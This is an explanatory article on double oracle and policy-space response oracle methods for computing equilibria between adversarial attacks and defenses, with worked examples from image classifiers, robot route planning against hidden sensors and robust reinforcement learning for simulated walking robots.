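# Double oracle and population-based methods for robust perception: computing equilibria between attacks and defenses

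## The game between a classifier and its attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers often study this as a zero-sum game in which a defender chooses a model, an attacker chooses how to alter the inputs, and the attacker gains whatever accuracy the defender loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that finite games of this kind have a solution, and a computer can find it quickly when the whole game fits in a table. A game between neural networks and possible attacks on them is too large for such a table. Double oracle and its generalization, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), are algorithms for games of that size. They start from a few strategies on each side, solve the small game between them, add each side's best reply to that solution, and repeat. They usually produce a set of models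 with a probability for each, rather than a single best model.

### Adversarial examples and the limits on them

The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a pattern too faint to see changed a neural network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The method needs a single step. It computes how the network's loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) responds to a small change in each pixel, and then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

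x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack in later work, takes many smaller steps of this kind. After each step, it brings any pixel value that has changed by more than the rules allow back to the limit.

The attacker needs limits, because otherwise it could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. For images, the usual rule caps the change to each pixel value. An ordinary digital image stores these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the common setting, ε = 8/255, lets the attacker raise or lower each one by at most 8, about 3% of the range. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, has 98 models at this setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the larger photographs of ImageNet,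 RobustBench uses 4/255. The cap is a convenient stand-in for "a change that a person would not notice", but Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that real-world attacks often do not stay within it.

Eight steps are more than enough to fool a network without a defense. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the accuracy of face-recognition networks fell from 95% to 96% on clean images to 0% under attack at almost exactly this setting. Hardened networks do much better. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 91.1% and a robust accuracy of 65.9%, as the leaderboard stood in March 2026. Both works used AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack, so a better attack can lower it.

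The rules must also specify what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks, along with the attacker's goals and capabilities. The common assumption most favorable to the attacker is white-box access. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) defines this as access to the architecture, the gradients and any preprocessing, with unlimited queries to the classifier. Under this definition, the attacker still cannot see or influence the outcome of any random choice the defense makes.

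### The minimax problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the contest into one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

It reads from the inside out. For each input x with label y, the attacker picks from the set S of allowed changes the δ that makes the loss largest. E averages over the inputs, and the defender picks the weights θ that keep this average small. Loss suits training, because it responds smoothly to small changes in the weights. For reading the game, accuracy is easier, and the signs flip. If u(d, a) is the robust accuracy of defense d against attack a, the defender looks for

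max over d of min over a of u(d, a).

In this game, an attack is a rule that turns every input into an altered version, and a defense is a trained model together with its input processing. Each such attack or defense is a pure strategy. A player can also randomize by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies. A mixed defense consists of several trained models, and the system draws one at random for each input.

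### Two classifiers, two attacks

Suppose the defender has two classifiers, A and B. Attack 1 always fools A and never B, while attack 2 always fools B and never A. The payoff table holds the robust accuracies:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier B | 100% | 0% |

Attack 1 reduces A's accuracy to 0%, and attack 2 does the same to B, so a defender who always uses the same classifier scores 0% against the best attack. If the defender instead uses A with probability p and B otherwise, the expected accuracy is 1 − p under attack 1 and p under attack 2, and the attacker chooses whichever attack gives the lower accuracy. The defender does best at p = 1/2, where the expected accuracy is 50% under either attack. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compare such configurations to matching pennies, the children's game in which one player wins if two coins match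 and the other wins if they differ.

The attacker can also flip a coin, which holds the defender to 50% accuracy whatever the defender does. The two coin flips form a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by deviating alone. The value of the game is 50% accuracy, since the defender can guarantee at least that much and the attacker can prevent any more. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in each of the four cells one player would gain by switching.

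For a bigger table the same reasoning becomes a linear program, which Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, writes out. Choose probabilities p(d), non-negative and adding up to 1, and the largest number v such that

Σ over d of p(d) · u(d, a) ≥ v for every attack a.

The largest such v is the value of the game, and the probabilities that achieve it are the defender's optimal mixture. Computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

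A best response is the strategy that does best against what the other player is doing. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, use it to define exploitability: the total that the players would gain if each switched to a best response while the other stood still. Take a defender who uses A 70% of the time against an attacker who flips a coin. Expected accuracy is 50%. By switching to attack 1 the attacker pushes it down to 30%, a gain of 20 points. The defender can gain nothing, since A and B do equally well against a coin flip, so exploitability is 20 points. At an equilibrium it is zero. (*Approximate exploitability* (2020) divides the total by the number of players, which would make it 10.)

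The coin flip scores 50% only because no single perturbation fools both A and B. If the attacker has a third attack that does fool both, the table gains a column of zeros, and every mixture of A and B scores 0% against that attack.

Real data contain inputs of both kinds, and Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which the attacker can fool each classifier, and q the share on which the attacker can fool either of them but never both with the same perturbation. Mixing beats the better classifier if and only if q is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best mixture then always uses each classifier with probability 1/2, and its error rate is (η₁ + η₂ − q)/2. If each classifier fails on 50% of inputs and q is 20%, the mixture fails on 40%. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that a large q is very hard to get in practice,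 because perturbations that fool one network tend to fool others too.

### Who moves when

In practice the defender usually moves first, because a company releases a model and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. With pure strategies, this order determines the score. In the two-by-two game, a defender who commits first scores 0%. If the attacker had to commit first, the defender would pick the classifier that the attack doesn't fool and score 100%. Mixed strategies close this gap. By von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games, the best accuracy the defender can guarantee by announcing a mixture equals the lowest accuracy to which the attacker can hold the defender by announcing one. The defender therefore loses nothing by moving first if it publishes the mixture "50% A, 50% B".

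Conitzer observes that randomizing is pointless if the opponent sees the result of the draw before moving. An attacker who learns that the coin has come up A will use attack 1, and the score returns to 0%.

The 50% also falls when the attacker can repeat an attempt. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same altered input repeatedly and needs only one error. If the defense answers each try correctly with probability p, it answers all N tries correctly with probability pᴺ. For the coin flip, that is about 0.1% after ten tries. Because the 50% is an average over single attempts, it fits a filter that each item passes through once much better than a login system that allows many tries.

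### Adversarial training and why it can go in circles

Ordinary adversarial training, the best-known defense, uses one model and one attack, each adapted to the other, rather than a mixture. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, PGD alters a batch of training images against the current weights, a training step adjusts the weights to fit the altered images, and the cycle repeats. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255 and seven PGD steps per image during training, the resulting model reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. A network of the same design reached 95.2% on clean images after normal training.

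Each side responds to the other's latest move and ignores all earlier ones. If both sides play full best responses in the two-by-two game, play cycles forever from A to attack 1, then B, then attack 2, and back to A. That game has no pure equilibrium, but *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) shows that alternating responses can also fail to reach equilibrium in a game that has a pure one.

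The classifier is linear: it multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results, and takes the sign of the sum as the label, +1 or −1. In the synthetic test, every input has one strong feature and about 2,000 weak ones. The strong feature agrees with the label 70% of the time, and the attacker cannot flip it. Each weak feature averages +0.01 in class +1 and −0.01 in class −1. The attacker may shift any feature by up to 0.02, which is more than enough to push a weak feature's average past zero.

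When a weak feature with an average of 0.01 in class +1 has a positive weight, the attacker's best reply is to subtract 0.02, which moves the average to −0.01. A model that fits the attacked data then gives the feature a negative weight. Against a negative weight, the attacker's best reply is to add 0.02 to the original feature, which moves the average to +0.03, and the next model makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that a nonzero weight on such a feature never keeps its sign from one round to the next. They also prove that, with enough weak features and strong enough regularization (a penalty on large weights), the model keeps using these features and training never converges.

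At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts each weak feature only as far as zero, by 0.01 instead of the full 0.02. The feature then carries no information, so the model gives it no weight. An attacker who always uses the largest harmful shift will not reach this equilibrium. In the synthetic test, alternating training produced a model with perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Balcan and colleagues also trained a model with the attacker's exact best reply written into the training objective, so the attack changes with the weights. That model scored 70% with and without an attack, which is the accuracy possible using the strong feature alone.

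It is uncertain how much of this carries over to neural networks, because the proof assumes that both players reply optimally in every round. When Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, ordinary adversarial training did worse the more thoroughly the model replied. With one gradient step per round, it did about as well as the exact method. With two steps, its robust accuracy was 10 points lower than with one, and with three steps it was almost 20 points lower. Adversarial training of neural networks usually moves in small steps, which may partly explain why it works as well as it does.

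Another remedy is to keep training against earlier attacks. Using the same numbers, suppose the model trains against both attacks, with 0.02 subtracted from the weak feature in three-quarters of the class +1 inputs and added in the remaining quarter (and the reverse in class −1). The feature's average in class +1 is then 0.75 × (−0.01) + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0, so it is as useless to the model as it is at the equilibrium. Neither attack has this effect alone. Researchers who evolve competing populations of programs ran into the same cycles, and also found that populations lost traits that later became useful again. They responded by keeping archives of past strategies, as Bighashdel and colleagues recount. Double oracle also keeps past strategies, and it calculates the proportions in which to mix them by solving the payoff table.

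### Why nobody can write out the full table

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. If the attacker may shift each number by any whole number from −8 to +8, there are up to 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, ways to alter a single image. For comparison, *Approximate exploitability* puts two-player no-limit poker at about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points and calls a full traversal intractable. The payoff table has even more columns than this, because each column is an attack that fixes an alteration for every image. Each row is a setting of the classifier's real-valued weights, of which there are often millions, so in principle the number of rows is infinite. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the classical equilibrium theorems do not apply directly to this infinite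 game, but *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proved that approximate mixed equilibria always exist in it.

Fixing a small set of networks makes the problem smaller but still hard. With M classifiers, a perturbation matters only for which of them it fools, so the perturbations of one image fall into at most 2ᴹ groups. Solving the problem still requires finding out which of these groups are empty. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) proves that verifying the robustness of a randomized set of classifiers is NP-hard, so no known method does it in polynomial time in every case.

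People can solve only a restricted game, the table of attacks and defenses found so far. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) splits exploitability in the full game exactly into exploitability among the found strategies and a gap, which is the extra amount the players could gain from strategies nobody has found. In the toy game, before the third attack is found, the two coin flips have an exploitability of zero in the table and a gap of 50 points. Measuring the gap requires an exact best response in the full game. For neural networks, only approximate methods such as PGD are available, and they give a lower bound on exploitability, so a stronger search may still find a better attack when PGD finds none.

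## Robot path planning against hidden sensors: the double oracle algorithm (2003)

The double oracle algorithm comes from a problem in robotics. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, needed routes for robots that play laser tag in a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, with overturned tables and boxes as obstacles. In their main example, a robot must get from a fixed start to any of three goals while spending as little time as possible in view of a sensor. An adversary puts the sensor in one of four places, facing one of eight directions, for 32 possible placements. The planner has a map and knows which areas each placement would cover, but not which placement the adversary chose.

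McMahan and colleagues assume that the robot cannot tell when a sensor is watching it. A robot that could tell might look round a corner and turn back, and planning for that is much harder. Under this assumption, each side makes one choice at the start without seeing the other's. The classifier game has the same form when the defender draws a model at random and the attacker does not see which one was drawn.

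The payoff table gives the total cost of each route (row) under each sensor placement (column). The map is a grid. A step to a neighboring cell costs 1, and a cell in the sensor's view costs an extra 10 to 20, with the highest costs next to the sensor. The robot plays the defender's role, but it minimizes cost, whereas a classifier's owner maximizes accuracy. At the equilibrium, the robot picks at random among several routes, and the adversary almost always picks one of four placements, with probabilities of 18%, 42%, 11% and 28%.

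### Best responses without a list

Even a small map has far more routes than a computer could list, but Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard shortest-path method, can find the lowest-cost route from the cost of each step. It also works when the adversary randomizes over sensor placements. If a placement with a probability of 42% would add 10 to the cost of a cell, it adds 4.2 on average. Summing these averages over all placements gives each cell's expected cost, and the route with the lowest total expected cost is the robot's best response to the mixture.

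A best-response oracle is a procedure that returns a best response. The adversary's oracle in the 2003 work is cruder than Dijkstra's algorithm. It computes the expected cost of the robot's mixed strategy under every sensor placement and picks the placement with the highest cost.

McMahan and colleagues first describe a "single oracle" algorithm, which uses only the robot's oracle and applies Benders' 1962 decomposition method. It finds routes one at a time but keeps every sensor placement in the linear program, which is practical for 32 placements. An adversary who puts sensors in two out of 100 places has 4,950 possible placements. On the largest map, the costs for 32 placements took up about 236 MB, so 4,950 would need about 36 GB, and the test machine had 512 MB of memory. The double oracle algorithm needs to keep only the placements that the adversary's oracle has returned.

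### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm works for any table, so it also applies to the classifier game, where u(d, a) is again the robust accuracy of defense d against attack a. It keeps a set D of defenses and a set A of attacks, each starting with one arbitrary member. Every round has four steps.

1. Solve the restricted game between D and A. The defender's linear program is the same as for a full table, but limited to D and A. It gives the probabilities p(d) and the accuracy w that they guarantee against every attack in A. The attacker's program chooses probabilities q(a) and the smallest w such that Σ over a in A of q(a) · u(d, a) ≤ w for every defense d in D. Both arrive at the same w, the value of the restricted game.
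2. Search all attacks in the full game for the one that lowers the accuracy of the mixture p the most. Call the resulting accuracy L.
3. Search all defenses in the full game for the one that scores highest against the mixture q. Call its accuracy U.
4. If U − L is below a chosen tolerance ε, stop and return p and q. Otherwise add the new attack to A and the new defense to D, and begin another round.

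Both searches need to cover only pure strategies, because a mixture's result is an average of its members' results and so never beats the best of them.

### Why the bounds hold and the algorithm ends

In every round, the value v* of the full game lies between L and U. A defender who plays p scores at least L against any attack, and v* is the most that any mixture of defenses can guarantee, so L ≤ v*. An attacker who plays q holds every defense to U or less, and v* is the lowest accuracy to which any mixture of attacks can hold the defender, so v* ≤ U.

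The defender would gain U − w by switching to a best response, and the attacker would gain w − L. The sum of these gains is U − L, the gap between the bounds, which is the exploitability of the pair (p, q). The stopping test in step 4 therefore measures exploitability in the full game.

McMahan and colleagues prove that in a finite game the algorithm ends at an equilibrium even with a tolerance of zero. If there are m defenses and n attacks, the sets start with two strategies in total, and every round adds at least one more until the last, when neither oracle returns a new strategy. The algorithm therefore runs for at most m + n − 1 rounds.

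Suppose that a round has reached that point. The best defense against q is already in D, and no member of D scores more than w against q, so U ≤ w. The best attack on p is already in A, and p scores at least w against every member of A, so L ≥ w. Together with the bounds on the value, this gives

w ≤ L ≤ v* ≤ U ≤ w,

so all four numbers are equal. Neither player can gain by deviating to any strategy in the full game, including those that no oracle ever returned, so p and q form a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

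### Three defenses against three attacks

A small example shows the bounds at work. The robust accuracies are:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| d2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| d3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Start with d1 and a1. The attacker's best reply to d1 is a2, which cuts accuracy to 0.20. The defender's best reply to a1 is d1 itself, at 0.60. The value must therefore lie between 0.20 and 0.60, and a2 joins the set of attacks. The remaining rounds follow in the same way:

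| Round | Defender's mix | Attacker's mix | L | U | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | a1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | a2 |
| 2 | d1 | a2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | d2 |
| 3 | 38% d1, 62% d2 | 54% a1, 46% a2 | 0.254 | 0.415 | a3 |
| 4 | 60% d1, 40% d2 | 53% a2, 47% a3 | 0.34 | 0.423 | d3 |
| 5 | 9% d1, 15% d2, 76% d3 | 45% a1, 47% a2, 7% a3 | 0.404 | 0.404 | none |

In round 3, the restricted game has two defenses and two attacks. The defender's mix scores 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p) against a1 and 0.2p + 0.55(1 − p) against a2, where p is the probability of d1. Both scores are 0.415 at p = 0.385. Defense d3 would score 0.40 against the attacker's mix, so the defender has no better reply and U is 0.415. Attack a3, which is not yet in the table, cuts the accuracy of the defender's mix to 0.5 × 0.385 + 0.1 × 0.615 = 0.254.

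In round 4, the upper bound rises from 0.415 to 0.423 because the new attack mix is slightly worse for the attacker than the old one. The earlier bound is still valid, so the pseudocode in McMahan's *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (2006) keeps the highest L and the lowest U found so far, along with the mixtures that produced them. After round 4, the value is therefore between 0.34 and 0.415.

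How much the defender gains by mixing depends on which models are available. With only d1 and d2, the better model guarantees 0.20 and the best mixture guarantees 0.34, because each model covers much of the other's weakness. Once d3 is available, the defender can guarantee 0.40 by always using it. The full equilibrium adds less than half a percentage point and requires the defender to maintain three models instead of one. Comparing the final mixture only with d1 would credit randomization with an improvement that comes almost entirely from d3.

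The example also shows the algorithm at its least efficient. It took five rounds, the most that a three-by-three game allows, and used every strategy. Solving a single linear program for the whole table would have been quicker. Double oracle saves work only when most strategies never have to enter the table.

### Running times on the laser-tag map

McMahan and colleagues tested double oracle on the map of the hall, at several grid sizes and with different numbers of sensor placements. They compared it with a direct linear program that describes the whole game. The direct program is much smaller than a list of routes. It has a variable for the cost of reaching a goal from each cell, a probability for each placement, and a constraint for each cell and each of the 16 directions in which the robot can leave it. On a grid of 135 × 113 cells, it has 244,080 constraints.

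| Grid | Placements | Direct program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 16 | not tried | 39.8 s | 17 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 s | 15 |

The ratios range from 12 to 476, but the largest ones overstate the algorithm's advantage because CPLEX 7.1, the solver for the direct program, was running short of memory on the two middle grid sizes. On the smallest grid, double oracle was 30 times faster with 32 placements and 12 times faster with 328. Its times also leave out some overhead from calling CPLEX. Solvers have improved greatly since then. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that over 21 years commercial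 solvers doubled in speed about every 13 months on a benchmark of mixed-integer problems, a related type. The 2003 ratios are therefore a poor guide to how the two methods would compare today.

The speed-up came from Dijkstra's algorithm exploiting the structure of the route-planning problem, which a general solver does not do, and this reason still applies. The robot's oracle accounted for at least 90% of the running time, while the linear programs for the restricted games took almost none.

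The number of rounds is more useful for judging how the method scales. With 32 placements, double oracle needed 15, 14 and 15 rounds on grids of 2,430, 15,255 and 60,794 cells. A finer grid multiplies the possible routes, but most of the new routes are small variations on old ones. Raising the number of placements from 32 to 328 on the same grid increased the rounds from 15 to 47. In these tests, the number of rounds depended on how many substantially different options the adversary had, and hardly at all on the number of rows in the table.

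A theorem in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* helps explain why small sets of strategies can be enough. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has c pure strategies, some mixture that draws evenly from a list of about ln(c)/(2ε²) strategies comes within ε of the best possible guarantee. Squaring the number of attacks only doubles the length of that list. For a million attacks and a tolerance of five percentage points, however, the formula still gives about 2,800 entries, far more than the laser-tag problems needed. The theorem also proves only that a short list exists, and double oracle may take a long time to find one. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) describes games in which the algorithm needs exponentially many rounds.

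### Road maps and ocean currents

Later route planners apply the same method to much larger maps. In *Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025), a supply vehicle crosses a real road network while an adversary attacks a limited set of road segments. The vehicle's oracle is A*, which extends Dijkstra's algorithm with estimates of the remaining distance. The adversary's oracle chooses the most damaging segments that fit within a budget. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general, but dynamic programming solved it quickly enough here. On a map of Southern California with 56,410 junctions, the algorithm took 84 seconds and 140 rounds to bring the gap between the bounds to 0.1 or less at the largest of six budgets. On a smaller map of eastern Ukraine, it took less than three seconds at every budget.

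Mixing helped far more in this game than in the example with d3. On a second Californian map, with the adversary at full budget, a vehicle that always took the fastest road would get through 3% of the time. A fixed route chosen to avoid the most dangerous segments raised that to 10%, and the equilibrium mixture raised it to about 70%. Neither fixed route gave all-round protection as d3 did, because an adversary who knows the route can concentrate on it.

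The mixture was less reliable against an adversary stronger than the one modeled. When Černý and colleagues computed routes for an adversary with a budget of 1, the vehicle got through 90% of the time against that adversary but 50% of the time against one with a budget of 2. Routes computed for a budget of 2 would have gotten the vehicle through 83% of the time against the stronger adversary. The larger budget allows attacks that the first calculation excluded, so the value of the first game does not account for them.

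Hu, Jin and Yang (2026), in *The Price of Covertness*, also study hidden sensors, with a vehicle moving through uncertain ocean currents. The defender has only four possible sensor sites, which all fit in the table, so only the vehicle needs an oracle. Seven oracle calls brought the upper and lower bounds to within 0.4% of the value, and the vehicle's final strategy mixed four of the seven routes found. In a separate test with two sites, drawing one site at random and giving it the whole sensing budget guaranteed 34% more evidence of the vehicle's presence than the best fixed split of the same budget between the sites.

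### What can go wrong before the end

Double oracle rarely runs to an exact equilibrium in large games, so the quality of the intermediate mixtures matters. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give a three-strategy game in which these mixtures get worse. The second strategy beats the first by 1, and the third beats the second by 2. If both players start with only the first, each could gain 1 by switching to the second, so exploitability, the sum of the two gains, is 2. After one round, both have the first two strategies and always play the second. Each could now gain 2 by switching to the third, so exploitability rises to 4.

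Their remedy, anytime double oracle, chooses each player's mixture by how well it performs against every strategy the opponent has in the full game. Here it plays the first strategy two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, which lowers exploitability to 4/3. In round 3 of the classifier example, the same rule would have chosen 60% d1 and 40% d2, with a guarantee of 0.34 instead of 0.254. McAleer and colleagues prove that exploitability never rises under this rule. But each round requires solving a game in which one side has all its strategies, which is impractical when that side has too many to list.

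A best response can also be too specialized to help much later. Defense d2 entered the example because it scores 0.55 against a2, but it scores only 0.10 against a3. In poker, McMahan found that a best response may play arbitrarily badly in situations that the opponent's current mixture never produces. To make the response sensible in those situations too, he had the oracle respond to a mixture that always included a tiny share of the opponent's best strategy so far.

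Memory was also a problem in poker, because the basic algorithm never discards a strategy and each one took about 7 MB. McMahan limited each player to 55 strategies and merged the least-used ones. On a simplified version of the game, this variant got within 20 cents of equilibrium in 130 minutes, while CPLEX took 110 hours. On the smallest poker problem he tried, CPLEX was faster.

A classifier's weights can take infinitely many values, so we can no longer show that the algorithm stops by arguing that the strategies eventually run out. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) proves that it still stops after finitely many rounds for any positive tolerance, provided that the payoff changes continuously with the strategies. Loss usually meets this condition, but accuracy does not, because it jumps whenever a small change in the weights flips a prediction.

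All these guarantees also assume that the oracles find true best responses. Dijkstra's algorithm finds them for a robot on a grid. PGD may miss the strongest attack on a neural network, and then the reported L is too high. If the attacker's oracle had missed a3 in round 3 of the example, both bounds would have been 0.415 and the algorithm would have stopped. The defender would have deployed a mixture of d1 and d2 with a supposed guarantee of 41.5%, although a3 could cut that to 25.4%. It would also never have found d3. PSRO has neither exact bound, because it learns its responses and estimates payoffs by simulation.

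## Simulated robots with corrupted sensor readings: learned best responses (2023)

A walking robot's best response to an opponent is an entire way of moving. No equivalent of Dijkstra's algorithm can compute it, so in practice engineers find one by training a neural network. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) build that training into the double oracle loop. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced PSRO for games between learning agents in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023), Liang, Sun and colleagues used it to train simulated robots against an adversary that corrupts their sensor readings.

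### What PSRO changes in double oracle

In PSRO a strategy is a policy, a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. Each player starts with a policy that acts at random, and in every round the algorithm trains one new policy per player by reinforcement learning. The learner tries actions over many episodes (complete runs of the task) and adjusts its network toward those that earned more reward. In each episode it faces a fixed policy drawn from the opponent's current mixture. Because the opponents don't change during training, this is an ordinary single-player problem, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can serve as the oracle. The oracle returns a good response but doesn't guarantee that it is the best one.

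The payoffs also become estimates. McMahan and colleagues could calculate the exact cost of a route, but scoring two neural networks against each other requires running them and averaging the rewards. If each side has k policies, adding one to each side creates 2k + 1 new cells in the payoff matrix to estimate this way. The standard error of each estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. If rewards have a standard deviation of 250, a cell based on 100 episodes has a standard error of 25, and halving that takes 400 episodes.

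PSRO also leaves open which mixture of the opponent's policies each new policy should respond to, and Lanctot and colleagues show that several older algorithms differ only in this choice. In alternating training, each player responds only to the opponent's newest policy, so training can cycle, as ordinary adversarial training does. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player responds to all the opponent's past policies, weighted equally. In double oracle, each player responds to the opponent's equilibrium mixture in the restricted game.

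Responses to the equilibrium can be too specialized, as McMahan found in poker, so the equilibrium is not always the best target. Lanctot and colleagues deal with this by guaranteeing every opponent policy a minimum probability of being drawn. In Leduc poker, which is played with six cards, exploitability was lowest when they divided 40% of the probability equally among the policies, which guarantees each of ten policies at least 4%.

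Their experiments also show how badly a network can overfit to a single opponent. They trained pairs of agents to play laser tag on small grids, then matched agents with partners from separate training runs that differed only in the random seed. On one map, the average reward fell from 30.4 to 20.0. On another, where the agents could see less of the grid, it fell from 20.2 to 5.7. Agents from a parallel version of PSRO with ten levels of policies lost much less when they changed partners, 5.5% on the first map and 15% on the second. Five levels did almost as well as ten on the second map.

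In Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability fell quickly at first but leveled off above that of a neural version of fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues suspect this is because PSRO mixes by drawing one complete policy for the whole game, whereas neural fictitious play learns an average strategy that can randomize at each decision.

### Two limits on a false reading

Liang and colleagues call their version of PSRO GRAD, for "game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defense". They tested it in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where a controller receives readings such as joint angles and velocities and sets how hard to drive each joint. The payoff is the total reward over an episode, which the controller is trained to maximize and the adversary to minimize.

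At time step t the body is in state s_t, but the controller receives s_t + p_t, where p_t is the adversary's perturbation. The false reading doesn't move the body directly. It leads the controller to choose the wrong action, and the body then moves accordingly. Two limits apply:

‖p_t‖ ≤ ε

‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄

The limit ε caps the size of the perturbation at each step, like the cap on pixel changes in an image, and ε̄ caps how much the perturbation may change from one step to the next. Liang and colleagues call perturbations that obey both limits temporally coupled. They usually set ε̄ to one-fifth of ε. Their motivating example is strong wind, which rarely reverses direction from one moment to the next.

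Suppose ε is 0.10 and ε̄ is 0.02 for a single sensor. An adversary then needs ten steps to change the perturbation from +0.10 to −0.10. Without the second limit, it needs only one. Two perturbations within the first limit can differ by at most 2ε, so the second limit has no effect once ε̄ reaches 2ε. *TCRL* (2026) keeps the second limit but lets ε̄ adapt during the episode.

Every coupled attack is therefore also a standard attack, so a perfect attacker could not do more damage by accepting the second limit. In the experiments, however, the trained attackers did well against WocaR-PPO, an earlier robust controller, with ε̄ at 0.02, and did less damage as the limit was loosened. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that a steady push in one direction is hard to balance against, and that a smaller set of attacks is easier to search. This is plausible, but it also means that the attackers with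 looser limits missed stronger attacks that were available to them, so WocaR-PPO's score against those attackers overstates its robustness.

### How GRAD trains its populations

GRAD keeps a set of controllers, a set of adversaries, a payoff table of average rewards, and an equilibrium mixture for each side. One round goes as follows.

1. Train a new controller on readings corrupted by adversaries drawn from the current mixture of adversaries.
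2. Train a new adversary against controllers drawn from the current mixture of controllers. Its reward is the negative of theirs.
3. Add both to their sets, and run the pairs that have not yet met to fill the empty cells of the payoff table.
4. Solve the table for the new equilibrium mixtures.

The rounds continue until the estimated exploitability is low enough, and the method outputs the final pair of mixtures. Both sides learn with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and use small networks with one recurrent layer of 64 units. The two limits start at zero and rise to their full values over the first half of training, so the controllers can learn to walk before the attacks become severe.

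GRAD uses PA-AD to attack sensor readings. PA-AD splits the task in two so that the adversary doesn't have to learn to choose a false value for every sensor. A learned "director" chooses which way to push the controller's behavior, and a separate calculation finds a permitted false reading that pushes it that way. Liang and colleagues also trained adversaries that alter the controller's commands instead of its readings, and mixed adversaries that do both.

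Like other PSRO methods, GRAD mixes complete controllers, so it draws one controller for a whole episode, whereas a mixed defense for images draws a new model for every input. During an episode, the adversary sees how the body moves and its network has a memory, so it could in principle identify the controller and adapt. The matching-pennies argument for randomizing assumes that the attacker never learns the outcome of the draw. That assumption is much less plausible over a long episode, although the adversaries in GRAD's training can exploit the same clues.

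### The test and its results

The five tasks are Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs), HalfCheetah, Ant (four legs) and Humanoid. Liang and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and reported the run with the median robust performance, so that one lucky run would not skew the comparison. They then trained new adversaries from scratch against each finished agent and averaged its reward over 100 episodes under the strongest attack.

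For sensor attacks, the most informative comparison is with PA-ATLA-PPO, which trains one controller and one adversary in alternation. Liang and colleagues ran it with both standard and temporally coupled adversaries. Like GRAD, the coupled version trains against temporally coupled attacks, but it has no population, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the benefit of PSRO. The other main baseline, WocaR-PPO, estimates its worst-case reward without training an adversary.

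Under temporally coupled attacks on the sensor readings, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest competing method's. When the adversary altered commands, GRAD led on Humanoid by 17% under standard attacks and by 40% under temporally coupled ones. Against mixed adversaries without temporal coupling, it led on all five tasks, by more than 20% on Humanoid. With temporal coupling, its lead was at least 10% on every task and reached 30% on several. Without any attack, its reward was comparable to the other methods'.

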